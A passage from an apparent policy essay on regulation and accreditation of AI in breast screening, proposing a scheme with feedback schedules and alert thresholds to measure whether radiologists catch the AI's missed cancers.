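Article 26 also requires hospitals to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. That minimum is far too short for a benchmarking scheme in breast screening. By the time the next screening revealed a missed cancer, a hospital that had deleted its logs after six months would have no record of what the reader saw.

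Sandborg and colleagues explain that the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals in the United States, requires them to evaluate each clinician's performance continuously. Hospitals choose many of the measures themselves, so they could include AI use, but the requirement is much older than today's AI and concerns clinical practice in general. In September 2025, the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published voluntary guidance on AI. It recommends that hospitals monitor the quality of their AI tools, report safety events confidentially and train their staff.

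Radiology practices that want accreditation from the American College of Radiology (ACR) can choose either score-based peer review or peer learning. Practices that choose score-based review must produce summary statistics for each physician and compare them. Those that choose peer learning must have a policy of keeping its content separate from individual evaluations, and must state how much time the programme's leaders have for the work. The ACR is preparing RADPEER QI, a new system that will combine peer review and peer learning. It also runs a recognition programme for practices that use AI and plans formal AI accreditation, according to Radiology Business' *American College of Radiology to launch AI accreditation program*.

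Some of these rules require hospitals to monitor clinicians and others require them to monitor AI, but none requires them to measure how well clinicians catch the AI's errors. A hospital could satisfy every rule with radiologists and software that each perform well alone, and never find out that its radiologists miss most of what the software misses.

### A scheme for eight screening readers

Suppose a breast screening unit has eight readers who each read 5,000 mammograms a year. Two readers see each woman's mammogram, so the unit screens 20,000 women a year. If 7 in every 1,000 have cancer and the AI misses 10% of those cancers, it will miss 14 a year. The thresholds below are illustrative, and a real unit would have to set its own.

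For every mammogram, the reader enters a provisional decision (recall or no recall) before the AI's output appears. The system saves this decision, the AI's output exactly as the reader saw it, the software version and the final decision. Staff add biopsy results as they arrive, along with any cancers found by the end of the next screening round.

| How often | What each reader sees | What the whole unit sees |
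| --- | --- | --- |
| Monthly | Their own cases in which they changed their decision after seeing the AI's output, with any new biopsy results | An hour's discussion of anonymous cases, including cancers the AI left unmarked |
| Every three months | How often they withdrew a provisional recall when the AI had marked nothing, beside the range for the team | How often readers and the AI disagreed, and how many AI-missed cancers have come to light |
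| Twice a year | Their results on a 60-case test with AI output that includes five AI-missed cancers, compared with the best quarter of readers nationally | The team's average on the test |
| Yearly | A conversation about all of this with a colleague they have chosen | The team's error-catch rate, revised as later cancers appear |

Only the reader and the chosen colleague see the personal figures. The unit's lead receives a notice if a reader crosses one of the limits below, and nobody uses the figures to set pay. The unit's own 14 AI-missed cancers a year are too few to make up the tests, so it needs a national scheme or a network of hospitals to supply them.

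The scheme would take more than 310 hours a year, almost as long as the readings themselves, which would take about 333 hours at 30 seconds each. Ten extra seconds per reading add up to 111 hours across the unit. The monthly meetings take 96 hours, the tests take about 16, and a lead with two protected hours a week adds about 90. A unit that bought AI to reduce its workload would have to give up much of the time saved or run a smaller scheme with less frequent meetings.

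| What happens | Who or what comes under review | First response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First readers' provisional decisions disagree with the AI for more than 10% or fewer than 6% of women in a month, when 8% is usual | The AI | The lead checks for changes in the software, the scanners or the patients |
| Seven or more AI-missed cancers come to light in three months, when two or three are usual | The AI | The lead reviews the cases with the supplier and can switch the AI off |
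| The supplier updates the software, or the unit replaces a scanner | The AI | The unit tests the new arrangement on stored cases before relying on it |
| A reader withdraws provisional recalls twice as often as the rest of the team over three months | The reader's cases | The chosen colleague goes through them with the reader |
| A reader catches five or fewer of the 20 AI-missed cancers in two years of tests, when the average reader catches ten | The reader | The reader takes a second test with new cases |
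| Two or more readers cross a limit in the same period | The AI and the workload | The lead examines the software and the lists before anyone's performance |

The first limit uses provisional decisions because the unit can use them to detect a change in the AI even if every reader later defers to it. With about 1,667 women a month, the unit would expect 133 disagreements. The number would fall outside 100 to 167 by chance alone in only about three months in every thousand.

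The limit for individual readers is less certain. An average reader has a 2% chance of crossing it by chance, but among eight such readers there is about a 15% chance that at least one will do so in any two-year period. That risk is too high if crossing the limit starts a disciplinary process, but acceptable if it leads to another test. The chance that an average reader would fail two tests of this size is about 1 in 2,300, so a second failure would justify a formal review by people who take no part in the monthly meetings.
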